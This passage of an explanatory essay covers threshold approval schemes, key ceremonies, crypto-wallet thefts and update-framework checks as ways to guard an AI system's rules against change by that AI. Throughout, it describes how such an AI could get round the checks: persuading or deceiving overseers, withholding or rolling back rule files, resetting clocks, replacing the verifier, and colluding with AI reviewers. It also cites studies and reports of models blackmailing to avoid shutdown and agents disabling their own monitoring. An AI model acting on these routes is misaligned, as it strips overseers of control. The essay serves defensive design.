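The second bracket is the same sum that recovered the 7, so it equals s, and the total is a normal Schnorr signature. No single device or program ever had s. In the full protocol, each device combines two random numbers in a way that depends on the message and the list of signers, which prevents a forgery attack that worked against earlier designs. The devices must never reuse these numbers, because reuse can reveal the key.

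An attacker who controls the coordinator and up to k − 1 signers still cannot forge a FROST signature. Running the coordinator on A's laptop would therefore not let the AI forge an approval, but the AI could still ask the devices to sign a different message from the one the overseers discussed. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check what they are signing, so each overseer still needs a device with a trustworthy display.

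The coordinator can also block a signature, and so can any participating signer who sends a bad result or stops responding. If the result is bad, the coordinator can identify who sent it and try again with someone else.

FROST doesn't specify how to create the shares. If a dealer creates them, the whole key exists on the dealer's computer at least once. Alternatively, the overseers' devices can generate the shares jointly, so that the whole key is never in one place.

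FROST also relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invited researchers to submit threshold versions of current and quantum-resistant algorithms. By mid-October 2026, teams had presented 60 preliminary proposals to NIST, including FROST and at least three that produce signatures in the format of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard. The project is meant to collect reference material for future recommendations and does not itself set a standard.

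### Counting separate signatures

In a plain *multi-signature*, each overseer signs the same request with their own key. The verifier accepts the change once it has valid signatures from three different people on its list. Countersign, the approval app described earlier, already gives each person a separate key, so three of its approvals for the same request would be enough.

A multi-signature shows who approved, but a FROST signature looks the same whether it came from A, B and C or from C, D and E. The coordinator can identify the signers by checking each person's contribution against an individual public key. If the AI ran the coordinator, though, the company couldn't rely on the coordinator's log of who signed.

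| Method | Is the whole key ever in one place? | Does the proof show who approved? | What does the verifier check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme | Yes, whenever someone uses it | No | One signature |
| FROST | Only if a dealer created it | No | One signature |
| Multi-signature | There is no shared key | Yes | At least k signatures, against a list of people |

If version 13 turns out to be dangerous, the company will want to know which overseers approved it and what they thought they were approving. A multi-signature shows who signed, so it suits a group of five, where checking three signatures takes almost no computation. A threshold signature is more useful when the equipment that applies the change can check only one public key. Either way, the company has to protect the public key or list of signers that the verifier uses, as discussed in the section on who counts as an overseer.

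### How much protection three of five gives

Suppose an attacker has probability p of compromising each overseer, whether by theft, deception or bribery, and that success with one overseer doesn't affect the chances with another. The probability of compromising at least k of n overseers is

P = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

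If p is 0.05, the probability that the attacker compromises A, B and C but not D or E is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.00011. There are ten possible groups of three, so the probability of compromising exactly three overseers is about 0.0011. Adding the much smaller probabilities for four and five overseers gives about 0.0012, or 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single overseer.

The cost is that approval becomes impossible when too many overseers are away. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, the same formula with p = 0.1 gives the probability that at least three are unavailable at once, which is about 0.9%. Other thresholds strike a different balance:

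| Approvals required | Attacker compromises enough overseers (p = 0.05) | Too few overseers available (10% absence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring all five to approve would make an attack extremely unlikely, but about two-fifths of the time the company would be unable to change a rule. This matters most when the overseers urgently need to tighten a rule. An attacker can also cause a delay deliberately, since three overseers can block any change by refusing to answer.

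The result depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure accurately. Doubling p from 0.05 to 0.1 makes a successful attack on three of five overseers about seven times as likely.

The risk also depends on what p describes. If 5% of people are corrupt, the 0.12% applies once, to the group the company has chosen. But if p is the probability that an overseer carelessly approves a bad request, the attacker gets another chance with each request. Over 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 11%.

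The formula also assumes that the overseers fail independently. The section on approvers who are deceived, pressured or working together explains why that is often untrue.

### The DNSSEC root key ceremony

One of the best-documented examples of threshold authorization protects the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect a false answer. These signatures form a chain that leads back to a single root key.

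PTI manages the root key and carries out the IANA functions. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. A separate company, Verisign, holds the keys that sign the root's day-to-day data. PTI uses the root key to sign Verisign's public keys, normally at a quarterly ceremony.

The private root key is in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant computer that uses the key internally and exports it only in encrypted form for backup. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to reach and activate the module:

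| Role | People needed | What they make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Entry to the safe room, together with the internal witness |
| Internal witness | 1 | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator |
| Safe security controllers | 1 from each of two pairs | Access to the module and the credentials that activate it |
| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Activation of the module |

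The crypto officers are members of the internet community who are not affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Their credentials stay in the facility, in tamper-evident bags inside safe deposit boxes, and each officer takes home only a metal key. In an early draft of the procedure, *Root Zone KSK Ceremonies* (Schlyter, 2010), opening a box also requires a second key that the administrator keeps.

A month or two before a ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next quarter (CircleID, 2023). PTI must confirm that the file came from Verisign, either by checking a chain of earlier signatures or by having recognized Verisign representatives vouch for it. At the ceremony, the officers' credentials go into the module one at a time before the module signs the keys. At least three officers must stay while the module is active. No signature may be valid for more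 than 21 days or expire more than 180 days ahead, which limits the damage if someone obtains a bad signature.

The module may also ask for a PIN. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets and publishes a single PIN, 11223344, for every smartcard. The PIN therefore adds no secrecy, and the protection comes from the locks, the separate roles and the people watching.

External auditors attend each ceremony, cameras record all physical access, and the organizers broadcast the event live. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* also invited the public to apply for a few places in the room and to read the draft script beforehand. PTI reviews the logs after every ceremony, keeps them on site for at least a year and then archives them for at least ten more.

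The recordings and logs are essential because the signature doesn't show which officers took part. The module holds the whole key, so the ceremony uses neither a threshold signature nor a multi-signature. Physical barriers and the module itself enforce the quorum.

PTI designed the combination of roles so that the chance of finding enough dishonest people to misuse the key is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. By the formula above, the chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 1 in 270. Misuse also requires a dishonest controller from each pair, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 28,000. It also requires a dishonest person in each of the remaining two roles. If two people are eligible for each, the chance falls to about 1 in 3 million.

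PTI keeps encrypted backups of the root key, and secret sharing splits the key that decrypts them among seven other community members. Recovery requires five of the seven, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Anyone who can decrypt a backup can get the root key, so a weak quorum for recovery would have undermined the quorum for signing.

PTI also has a procedure for when too few people can attend. In a disaster, it may depart from its normal controls with its management's consent, provided it documents the change. Without such an exception, a crisis could leave part of the internet unable to verify names. But the exception also gives attackers a reason to cause or fake an emergency.

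The process is deliberately slow. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) describes the replacement of the root key. The new key first appeared on the root servers in January 2025 and took over on 11 October 2026, and ICANN plans to revoke the old one in January 2027. A company could hold a similar ceremony for rare decisions, such as replacing the key its verifier trusts, but it would be impractical for weekly rule changes.

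### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The US military requires at least two people for work on nuclear weapons. According to the Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), this is meant to prevent a person working alone from performing an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is similarly meant to ensure that nobody has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive while alone.

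A second person adds little protection if they can't follow the work. The US Air Force therefore requires both members of a team to have nuclear safety training, know the requirements of the task and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. Both must also be certified under a programme that assesses whether people are reliable enough to work with nuclear weapons. A verifier that counts signatures can't detect whether the second overseer understood the change or signed only because the first one had.

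The rule also takes effect earlier than an approval does. A person alone in a restricted area, called a no-lone zone, violates it by having the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if they touch nothing. The equivalent for the company would be to treat one person's ability to replace the rule file alone as a breach, before anyone does so.

Equipment can also enforce the rule. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, launching a missile from an American silo requires two keys that are too far apart for one person to turn at the same time. Some weapons also have coded locks, which the US Air Force lists alongside the two-person rule and reliability checks as safeguards against unauthorized use.

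Another restriction keeps people who know a nuclear weapon's vulnerabilities from also having access to it. A Department of Defense policy bars people with "Sigma 14" clearance from two-person teams that could give them access to a weapon. Sigma 14 covers sensitive information about how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation.

The two-person rule also has an emergency exception, which lets one person act alone if there is an immediate threat to people's safety or the weapon's security. Under the 2013 instruction, war exercises don't count as emergencies. The government has since revised some of its nuclear safety rules, and much of the detail is not public, so current practice may differ.

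### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organization using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint check on a phone.

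EU or national law may exempt uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. Those are some of the main uses of the technology, so the exception could be large. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

Article 14(5) concerns decisions based on an AI system's output, not changes to the system's constraints. It also sets a much lower standard of proof than the company needs. The Act's introductory text suggests that automatic records of the two checks in the system's own logs could be enough. If the AI could write to those logs, it could fake the records of both checks.

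## When approvers are deceived, pressured or working together

The calculation for three of five overseers assumed that an attacker has to succeed with each person separately. In a *common-cause failure*, one event defeats several supposedly independent approvers at once. At the company, the event might be a flaw in the approval app that all five overseers use, or a misleading explanation that all five read.

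### How a shared cause changes the odds

Suppose the attacker still has a 5% chance against each overseer, which gives an independent risk, P, of about 0.12%. Now add a 1% chance, q, that a single shared cause defeats all five. The total risk is

q + (1 − q)P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1%. That is nearly ten times the original figure, and the shared cause accounts for about 90% of it.

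| Approvals required | Independent failures only | With a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 23.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% |

Requiring more than three approvals barely helps, because the total can't fall below 1%. Training that halved the attacker's chance against each overseer would lower the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to 0.6%. The 1% is only an illustration, and a real company would have trouble estimating its own figure because it may not know what its overseers have in common until something goes wrong.

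### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was making a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, a wallet for long-term storage. Bybit (2025) said that day that an attacker had masked the signing interface, taken control of the wallet and removed more than $1.5 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record at the time. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed North Korean hackers.

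The multi-signature wallet needed approval from at least three of Bybit's authorized signers. The signers reviewed each transfer on a web page from a supplier, Safe, and then signed with their own keys. The page showed the transfer they expected, but the request that reached their signing devices would give the attackers control of the wallet (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

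Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. In a livestream two hours later, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers had seen the masked page, with the correct address and what looked like the correct data. He had a Ledger device but didn't check the data on its screen before signing.

On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had broken into several signers' devices. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) later published the wallet team's finding that the attackers had compromised the computer of one developer at Safe, the wallet's supplier. Outside researchers found no flaw in the wallet's contracts or in the web page's source code. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security firm Sygnia found altered code on every computer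 that Bybit had used to start and sign the transaction. Bybit said its investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own systems.

The attackers therefore didn't have to defeat three people separately. In terms of the ladder of claims, the right people used the right keys, but the same thing kept all three from seeing the change they were approving.

### Which check would have exposed it

A signer who compared the device's screen with the expected transfer could have noticed the difference. Rivas and colleagues recreated the expected and altered requests and found that they differed in the destination, the attached data and a field for the type of operation. Bybit's usual transfers only sent money, but the altered request made the wallet run outside code with the wallet's own powers.

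Most people would have found this hard to spot. The data appeared as long strings of characters, and Bybit had approved a legitimate request with the same operation type in January. Some devices can't display the fields, so the owner has to sign without being able to read the message. Rivas and colleagues had to infer part of what the signers saw, because the public evidence doesn't establish which details each device displayed.

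They suggest two defences that don't rely on a signer reading code. A wallet program that could only transfer money would have had no such operation to approve, and its requests would have been easier to read. Before each transaction took effect, an internal service could also have checked it against a fixed policy. Safe has since made its server check that each signature matches the request it accompanies. In the theft, they didn't match because the web page had restored the original request after signing.

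The company's equivalent of Safe's page is the software that turns version 13 into text on the overseers' screens. If one supplier writes that software for all five trusted devices, checking five screens provides little more assurance than checking one.

### Drift and Chainflip

In April 2026, an attacker took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency trading service. Any two members of its five-person Security Council could change its rules, with no waiting period. By the formula for independent failures, a two-of-five rule is already about 20 times easier to defeat than a three-of-five rule. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), written before Drift had published a full investigation, concludes that the attacker got two members to sign requests by misrepresenting what the requests would do.

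The members signed days before the theft. Approvals on Drift's blockchain normally expire after about 90 seconds, according to Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member, which cancelled the approvals the attacker had collected. By 30 March the attacker apparently had two approvals again. BlockSec suggests that the membership change may even have helped the attacker, because signers expect administrative requests at such times.

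Chainflip, a service for exchanging cryptocurrencies, lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Its approvers were 150 computers called validators, each holding a share of a signing key. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that 100 of them had to take part in a signature. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of 100 failing together would be effectively zero.

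But the validators all ran the same software. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) says a flaw in a networking library apparently let the attacker run code on validator machines and copy their key shares, though Chainflip hasn't confirmed every step. The theft involved no error of human judgement, but the same thing could happen to the company if its overseers all used the same model of phone.

### One signature, five possible reasons

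Bybit's and Drift's signers didn't know what they were approving. Overseers may also approve a harmful change they have read accurately. The verifier receives the same valid signature in both cases.

| Cause | Does the overseer understand the change? | Why they approve it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | No | The request misrepresents the change | A trusted display and an independent check |
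| Persuasion | They know the wording but misjudge its effect | An argument convinces them | Time, and advice from someone who hasn't heard the argument |
| Coercion | Yes | Someone threatens them | A way to raise an alarm secretly |
| Bribery | Yes | Someone pays them | Making their approval hard to prove to the briber |
| Collusion | Yes | They share a plan with the attacker or with other approvers | Approvers with different interests and employers |

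A threshold helps most against bribery when the briber has to approach people who might report it, because each approach adds to the risk of exposure. If the approvers already trust one another more than they trust the company, a threshold helps least, because one willing person can recruit the rest.

### Duress signals

A *duress signal* lets someone under threat appear to comply while secretly raising an alarm. For example, an approver might have a normal PIN and a second one that looks the same to an onlooker but alerts the company. Clark and Hengartner (2008) analysed such schemes in *Panic Passwords*, assuming that the attacker knows how the scheme works and so knows that a victim may lie. If there is only one panic password, the attacker can demand two different passwords and be sure that one is real. A scheme with many possible panic passwords avoids this.

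The signal also works only if somebody responds to it and the attacker can't tell that A used it. The second condition is hard to meet for a constraint change. If the verifier quietly discards A's approval, version 13 doesn't take effect, and an AI that wanted the looser rule will find out as soon as it tries to install something. If the verifier accepts the approval to protect A, the attacker gets the change. A waiting period between approval and installation makes the signal more useful, because during that period the attacker would see the same thing whether or not A had used it.

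### Coercion-resistant voting

Researchers on electronic voting have studied this problem in more depth, since people who vote at home may have someone standing over them. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) gives the standard definition, which is that a system is *coercion-resistant* if the coercer can't tell whether a voter obeyed. This is stronger than keeping ballots secret, because a coercer may also order someone to abstain, vote at random or hand over their credentials.

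Their design works as follows:

1. At registration, each voter receives a secret random credential. The officials publish an encrypted list of valid credentials.
2. To vote, a person posts an encrypted choice and an encrypted copy of the credential through an anonymous channel.
3. Under threat, the voter uses or hands over a fake credential, which looks just like a real one. The voter casts the real vote later, in private.
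4. The officials shuffle the ballots so that nobody can trace them. They then compare the encrypted credentials with the list, without revealing them, and discard ballots whose credentials don't match.

The design also discourages vote selling, because a buyer can't tell whether the seller has supplied a real credential. But it assumes that the coercer is absent during registration and that the voter has a private moment to vote. It also assumes that the voter's computer is trustworthy, the channel is anonymous, and enough of the officials are honest.

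People also have to keep track of which credential is real. In *E-Vote Your Conscience*, Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024) tested this in a mock election with 150 people in Boston. Of the 120 who learned about fake credentials, 96% understood their purpose, but 10% voted with a fake one by mistake.

Five overseers can't hide their individual choices among thousands of others, as voters in an election can. Suppose the attacker threatens A, B and C, and all three appear to approve version 13. If the rule doesn't change, the attacker knows from that outcome that at least one of them disobeyed, and no cryptography can conceal this.

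The company also wants proof of how each person decided, which a coercion-resistant election deliberately prevents. A multi-signature lets an auditor confirm that A approved version 13, but it also lets someone who bribed A confirm it. Hiding the signatures from everyone except the auditor would reduce the problem if A couldn't produce a copy and the auditor didn't leak one.

### Separate roles, delays and public logs

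Separating roles makes it harder to assemble a group that could misuse its power. The ceremony for the internet's root key, for instance, combines outside officers with staff who control the safes. This safeguard assumes that people in different roles have different incentives and sources of information. If everyone reports to the same executive, that executive can pressure the whole group. The signers at Bybit were separate people, but they all relied on the same web page for information about what they were signing.

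A *timelock* enforces a delay between approval and effect. BlockSec argues that one would have given Drift a chance to block the transfer of control. Without one, the attacker took over within minutes and then made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes. A delay helps only if somebody who can cancel the pending change examines it through a channel the attacker doesn't control. It also slows legitimate changes, including urgent ones.

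Public logs let outsiders look for changes that nobody should have approved. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The logs use linked hashes, so an operator who deletes or rewrites an entry leaves evidence. A log doesn't prevent a bad approval, and it helps only if people read it and check with each other that they all see the same version.

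The attack on Chainflip shows that a monitor can detect a theft without staff finding out. An automated warning appeared eight minutes after the attacker first took bitcoin, but the monitor was still on trial and had produced false alarms, so nothing alerted the staff. The attacker emptied a second vault 22 minutes after the warning. Chainflip later replaced its keys in about 12 minutes, from proposal to completion, so an immediate response to the warning might have saved the second vault.

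### How well AI systems persuade people

None of these measures detects a sincere mistake. If an AI convinces A that version 13 is safe, A will approve it with the real PIN and see no reason to cancel the change during the delay.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,242 Americans. People answered quiz questions while either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a particular answer by chat. The quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and the human persuaders could earn one for succeeding. People followed the model's suggestion 68% of the time and a human's 60% of the time. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points with the model and 8 with a human.

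*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions with a human or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over humans.

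A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit from personal details. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

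These experiments used older models and members of the public, many of whom had little reason to resist. An overseer knows the subject and expects the AI to have an interest in the answer. But an AI that works with A every day has months to learn which arguments A accepts, while the participants had only short conversations.

There is also evidence that models will try to pressure people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models access to email in a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid the shutdown, and no real person received a threat. The result measures a model's willingness to coerce someone in that situation, not how often an overseer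 would give in.

Persuasion can undermine a threshold even when no single event defeats every overseer. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are unconvincing, and each overseer has a 1% chance of approving them. The other 10% come with an excellent argument, which raises the chance to 41%. Each overseer's average is still 5%. But the chance that at least three of five approve is now about 3.3%, nearly 30 times the 0.12% that the original formula gives, because a request that fools one overseer is more likely to fool the others.

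Overseers who read the change separately before discussing it avoid persuading one another, but if the AI can write to all of them, it can still make the same argument to each.

### Do AI reviewers add independence?

An AI reviewer could reduce the risk that human approvers all make the same mistake. It doesn't get tired or fear for its job, and it can read every line of a long request. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, models that saw the full record caught nearly all the malicious requests. A reviewer that examined the data Bybit's signers received, rather than the web page, might have questioned an operation they overlooked.

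However, several reviewers may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement among three AI reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent reviewers.

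Bybit's experience also gives some reason for caution. The exchange already used AI systems to look for suspicious transactions, but Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point says in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they struggled to detect an attack on the approval process. Those systems analysed behaviour and transactions for signs of fraud, so this doesn't show how well a language model would review the request itself.

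A reviewer might also collude with the AI seeking the change, particularly if both are copies of the same model. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in *AI Control*, where one copy of GPT-4 checked code from another for hidden flaws. To discourage the reviewer from approving the other copy's flawed code, they mixed in flawed code of their own that the reviewer couldn't distinguish from it. A weaker model that people have more reason to trust is less likely to collude, but it may miss subtle problems.

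How the company counts the AI reviewer's answer matters as much as the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the reviewer replaced one human, so that a change needed approval from the reviewer and two of the five overseers. If the reviewer failed independently 5% of the time, the total risk would be about 0.11%, almost the same as when three humans must approve. If the AI that wanted the change controlled the reviewer, the risk would rise to 2.3%.

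If the company still required three humans to approve and the reviewer could only object, a compromised reviewer could not supply a missing approval. But it could block useful changes, and a favorable review could make the overseers less careful. If A, B and C all read "no problems found" before looking at version 13, the reviewer would be another shared source of error.

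## Who counts as an overseer, and what enforces the decision

The safeguards so far depend on two things that an overseer's signature alone can't protect. The verifier needs a list of which keys belong to A, B, C, D and E and how many of them must sign, and the enforcement point must install only what the verifier accepts. An attacker who can add keys to the list can sign changes without deceiving or bribing any overseer, and one who can edit the rule file directly can bypass the verifier and its list.

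### Enrolling a person

The company can enrol its five overseers in person. Someone who knows overseer A watches A set up a new device and register a fingerprint. The company then checks the device's attestation and records its public key under A's name. This is better evidence than a selfie sent from a laptop that the AI might control, although A could still register an assistant's finger later.

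If one enrolment administrator can record keys alone, that administrator can put anyone's key under A's name. An AI that gets the administrator's login can do the same.

### Lost devices and the weakest way back in

Sooner or later an overseer will lose a device, and the company needs a way to replace it. Suppose one administrator can assign a new key to any overseer after a phone call. An attacker has a 5% chance of deceiving or taking over that administrator, and can then replace three keys and approve anything. With a 0.12% chance of defeating three of the five overseers independently, the total risk is

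0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, more than 40 times the risk from the overseers alone. Better devices for the overseers would reduce only the second term, which is already tiny. The easiest recovery route therefore sets the strength of the whole arrangement.

The company could instead require three overseers to approve each replacement. B, C and D would vouch for A's new device, and no administrator could approve it alone. But if the company lost three devices at once, it would have too few overseers left to approve anything. If each device independently has a 2% chance of being out of action at a given time, the chance that at least three are is about 1 in 13,000. However, a fire in the office, or a faulty update to a phone model that all five use, could disable every device together.

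### Changing the list with The Update Framework

Software distributors have a similar problem. Millions of computers must check whether a new version of a program is genuine, even though the people entitled to sign it change over time. The Update Framework, a specification that grew out of work begun in 2009, describes how to do this when an attacker may control the server that delivers the files.

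The most important file is the *root file*, which lists the trusted keys for each role and the number of signatures each role requires. It also lists the keys that may sign the next root file. Every root file has a version number and an expiry date.

Applied to the company, the root file would be the list of overseers. Suppose the verifier trusts version 4, which names A to E and requires three signatures. E leaves and F takes over, so the overseers prepare version 5, which names A, B, C, D and F. Before the verifier accepts it, the verifier checks that:

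1. At least three people on version 4 have signed version 5.
2. At least three people on version 5 have signed it as well.
3. The new version number is exactly 5.

The verifier then stores version 5 and looks for version 6. When it finds no newer list, it checks that the latest one hasn't expired.

The first check prevents outsiders from appointing themselves. The second shows that enough people on the new list have working keys, so the company doesn't switch to a list that nobody can use. A, B and C are on both lists, so one signature from each satisfies both checks. F doesn't have to sign, so a mistake in recording F's key could go unnoticed until the company needs F's signature.

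The number of required signatures can also change. In the specification's example, the first root file requires two signatures and the second requires three, so the second needs signatures from two keys on the old list and three on the new one. Three overseers could also lower the requirement to one signature by approving a new list with a single key, and whoever held that key could then change any rule.

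Changes to the list therefore need at least as much protection as changes to the rules. If two of the five overseers could change the list while rule changes required three, an attacker would target the list. By the earlier formula, the attacker's chance of success would be 2.3% instead of 0.12%.

A verifier that has been offline for years can catch up by downloading every intermediate list and checking each one against the list before it. The chain remains valid even if none of the original overseers still works at the company.

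### Keys for every day and keys for emergencies

The Update Framework separates root keys from the keys people use more often. Distributors should keep the root keys offline and use them only to change who is trusted. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* explains that when an everyday key leaks, the root holders bring their keys together and sign a new set. If a root key is missing, the holders of the remaining root keys can approve a replacement.

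The company could do the same with approval keys on the overseers' phones and root keys in separate safes. An AI that gained control of three phones could approve bad rule changes until somebody noticed. But it could not take over the list, and the overseers could use the root keys to shut it out.

If an attacker obtains enough root keys to meet the threshold, the distributor has to replace the root file "out of band", meaning by some route outside the update system. The specification warns that the attacker has probably installed malware by then and that safe recovery is nearly impossible.

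The first root file also has to arrive out of band, because there is no earlier list to check it against. At the company, anyone who can install or reinstall the verifier can choose the list it starts with. That person has more power than any three overseers, so the company needs several people present for the installation, as at the ceremony for the internet's root key.

### Old files, missing files and mismatched files

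Version numbers also protect against *rollback attacks*, in which an attacker resubmits an old file. If the overseers replace version 13 with a stricter version 14, the verifier records that it has accepted version 14 and refuses version 13. To restore the old wording, the overseers issue it as version 15. The protection works only if the AI can't reset the verifier's record.

An attacker who briefly controls the signing keys could publish a file with an enormous version number, which would make every later genuine file look out of date. The Update Framework calls this a *fast-forward attack*. To recover, the root holders replace the stolen keys, and each computer deletes the version records that those keys signed.

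In a *freeze attack*, the AI withholds version 14. The verifier keeps receiving version 13, which has nothing wrong with its signatures or version number. Expiry dates limit how long this can last. In the framework, an automated process frequently signs a short statement of which files are current. If no fresh statement arrives before the old one expires, the verifier detects that something is interfering. The key for these statements has to stay online, where it is easier to steal, but it can't be used to approve new files.

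The framework detects the problem but leaves the response to whoever uses it, so the company would have to decide in advance whether its agent stops or falls back to stricter rules. If the agent carried on under version 13, the expiry date would have no effect. Expiry also depends on an accurate clock, and an AI that could set the verifier's clock back could keep an old file valid past its expiry date. The specification lists wrong clocks among its open questions.

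The framework's defence against mismatched files would help with a problem from the section on trusted devices, where the AI delivered the approval for version 13 but held back the approval for extra monitoring. A signed *snapshot* lists which versions of all the files belong together. If the overseers put version 13 and the new monitoring settings in one snapshot, the verifier won't accept version 13 without those settings. The AI can still block both, which leaves version 12 in force.

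None of these checks examines what a file does. The specification describes the files as "opaque to the framework", so a disastrous rule with the right signatures and the right number would pass.

### A check the AI can't go around

A perfect proof of approval is useless if the AI can replace the verifier with a program that always accepts, edit the rule file in place, or start a second copy of itself that never reads the file. Both the service that checks approvals and the devices that produce them must be out of the AI's reach (see the section on trusted devices).

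An AI can cause this sort of failure without planning to escape control. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system while doing routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In an article on models that work for long periods, OpenAI also warns that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them.

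Security engineers call the remedy *complete mediation*, which means that every attempt to use a protected resource passes through a check. How close the company can come to this depends on the kind of constraint it is protecting.

| Constraint | What a checked signature fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The model receives the text that the overseers approved | Other text the model reads, and whether it obeys |
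| Permissions | The surrounding software applies the approved settings | Actions by routes that the software doesn't control |
| Training | The data or finished weights are the ones the overseers approved | Whether the training followed the plan, and how the model will behave |

### Written instructions: the Grok prompt

Developers give a chatbot its standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which the model reads before each conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated things.

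xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, called the change unauthorized. The company already had a review process for changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one had circumvented it. xAI promised to:

- publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on each change;
- add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review;
- set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

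xAI also reversed the change, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how the change got past review.

Three months earlier, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had expected the change to help and hadn't asked anyone for confirmation, according to Fortune (2025).

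xAI attributed the February change to an employee, and its promises after May were also about stopping employees. The review process seems to have been something that staff were supposed to follow, and at least one person was able to skip it. A verifier that refused any prompt without several approvals would have blocked an employee acting alone, unless that employee could also alter the verifier or add text after the check.

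Publishing the prompt offers a different kind of protection. Users found the February instruction because they could read Grok's prompt, and xAI then removed it. But outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic posts partly on a line in Grok's prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line never appeared in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever xAI deployed new ones.

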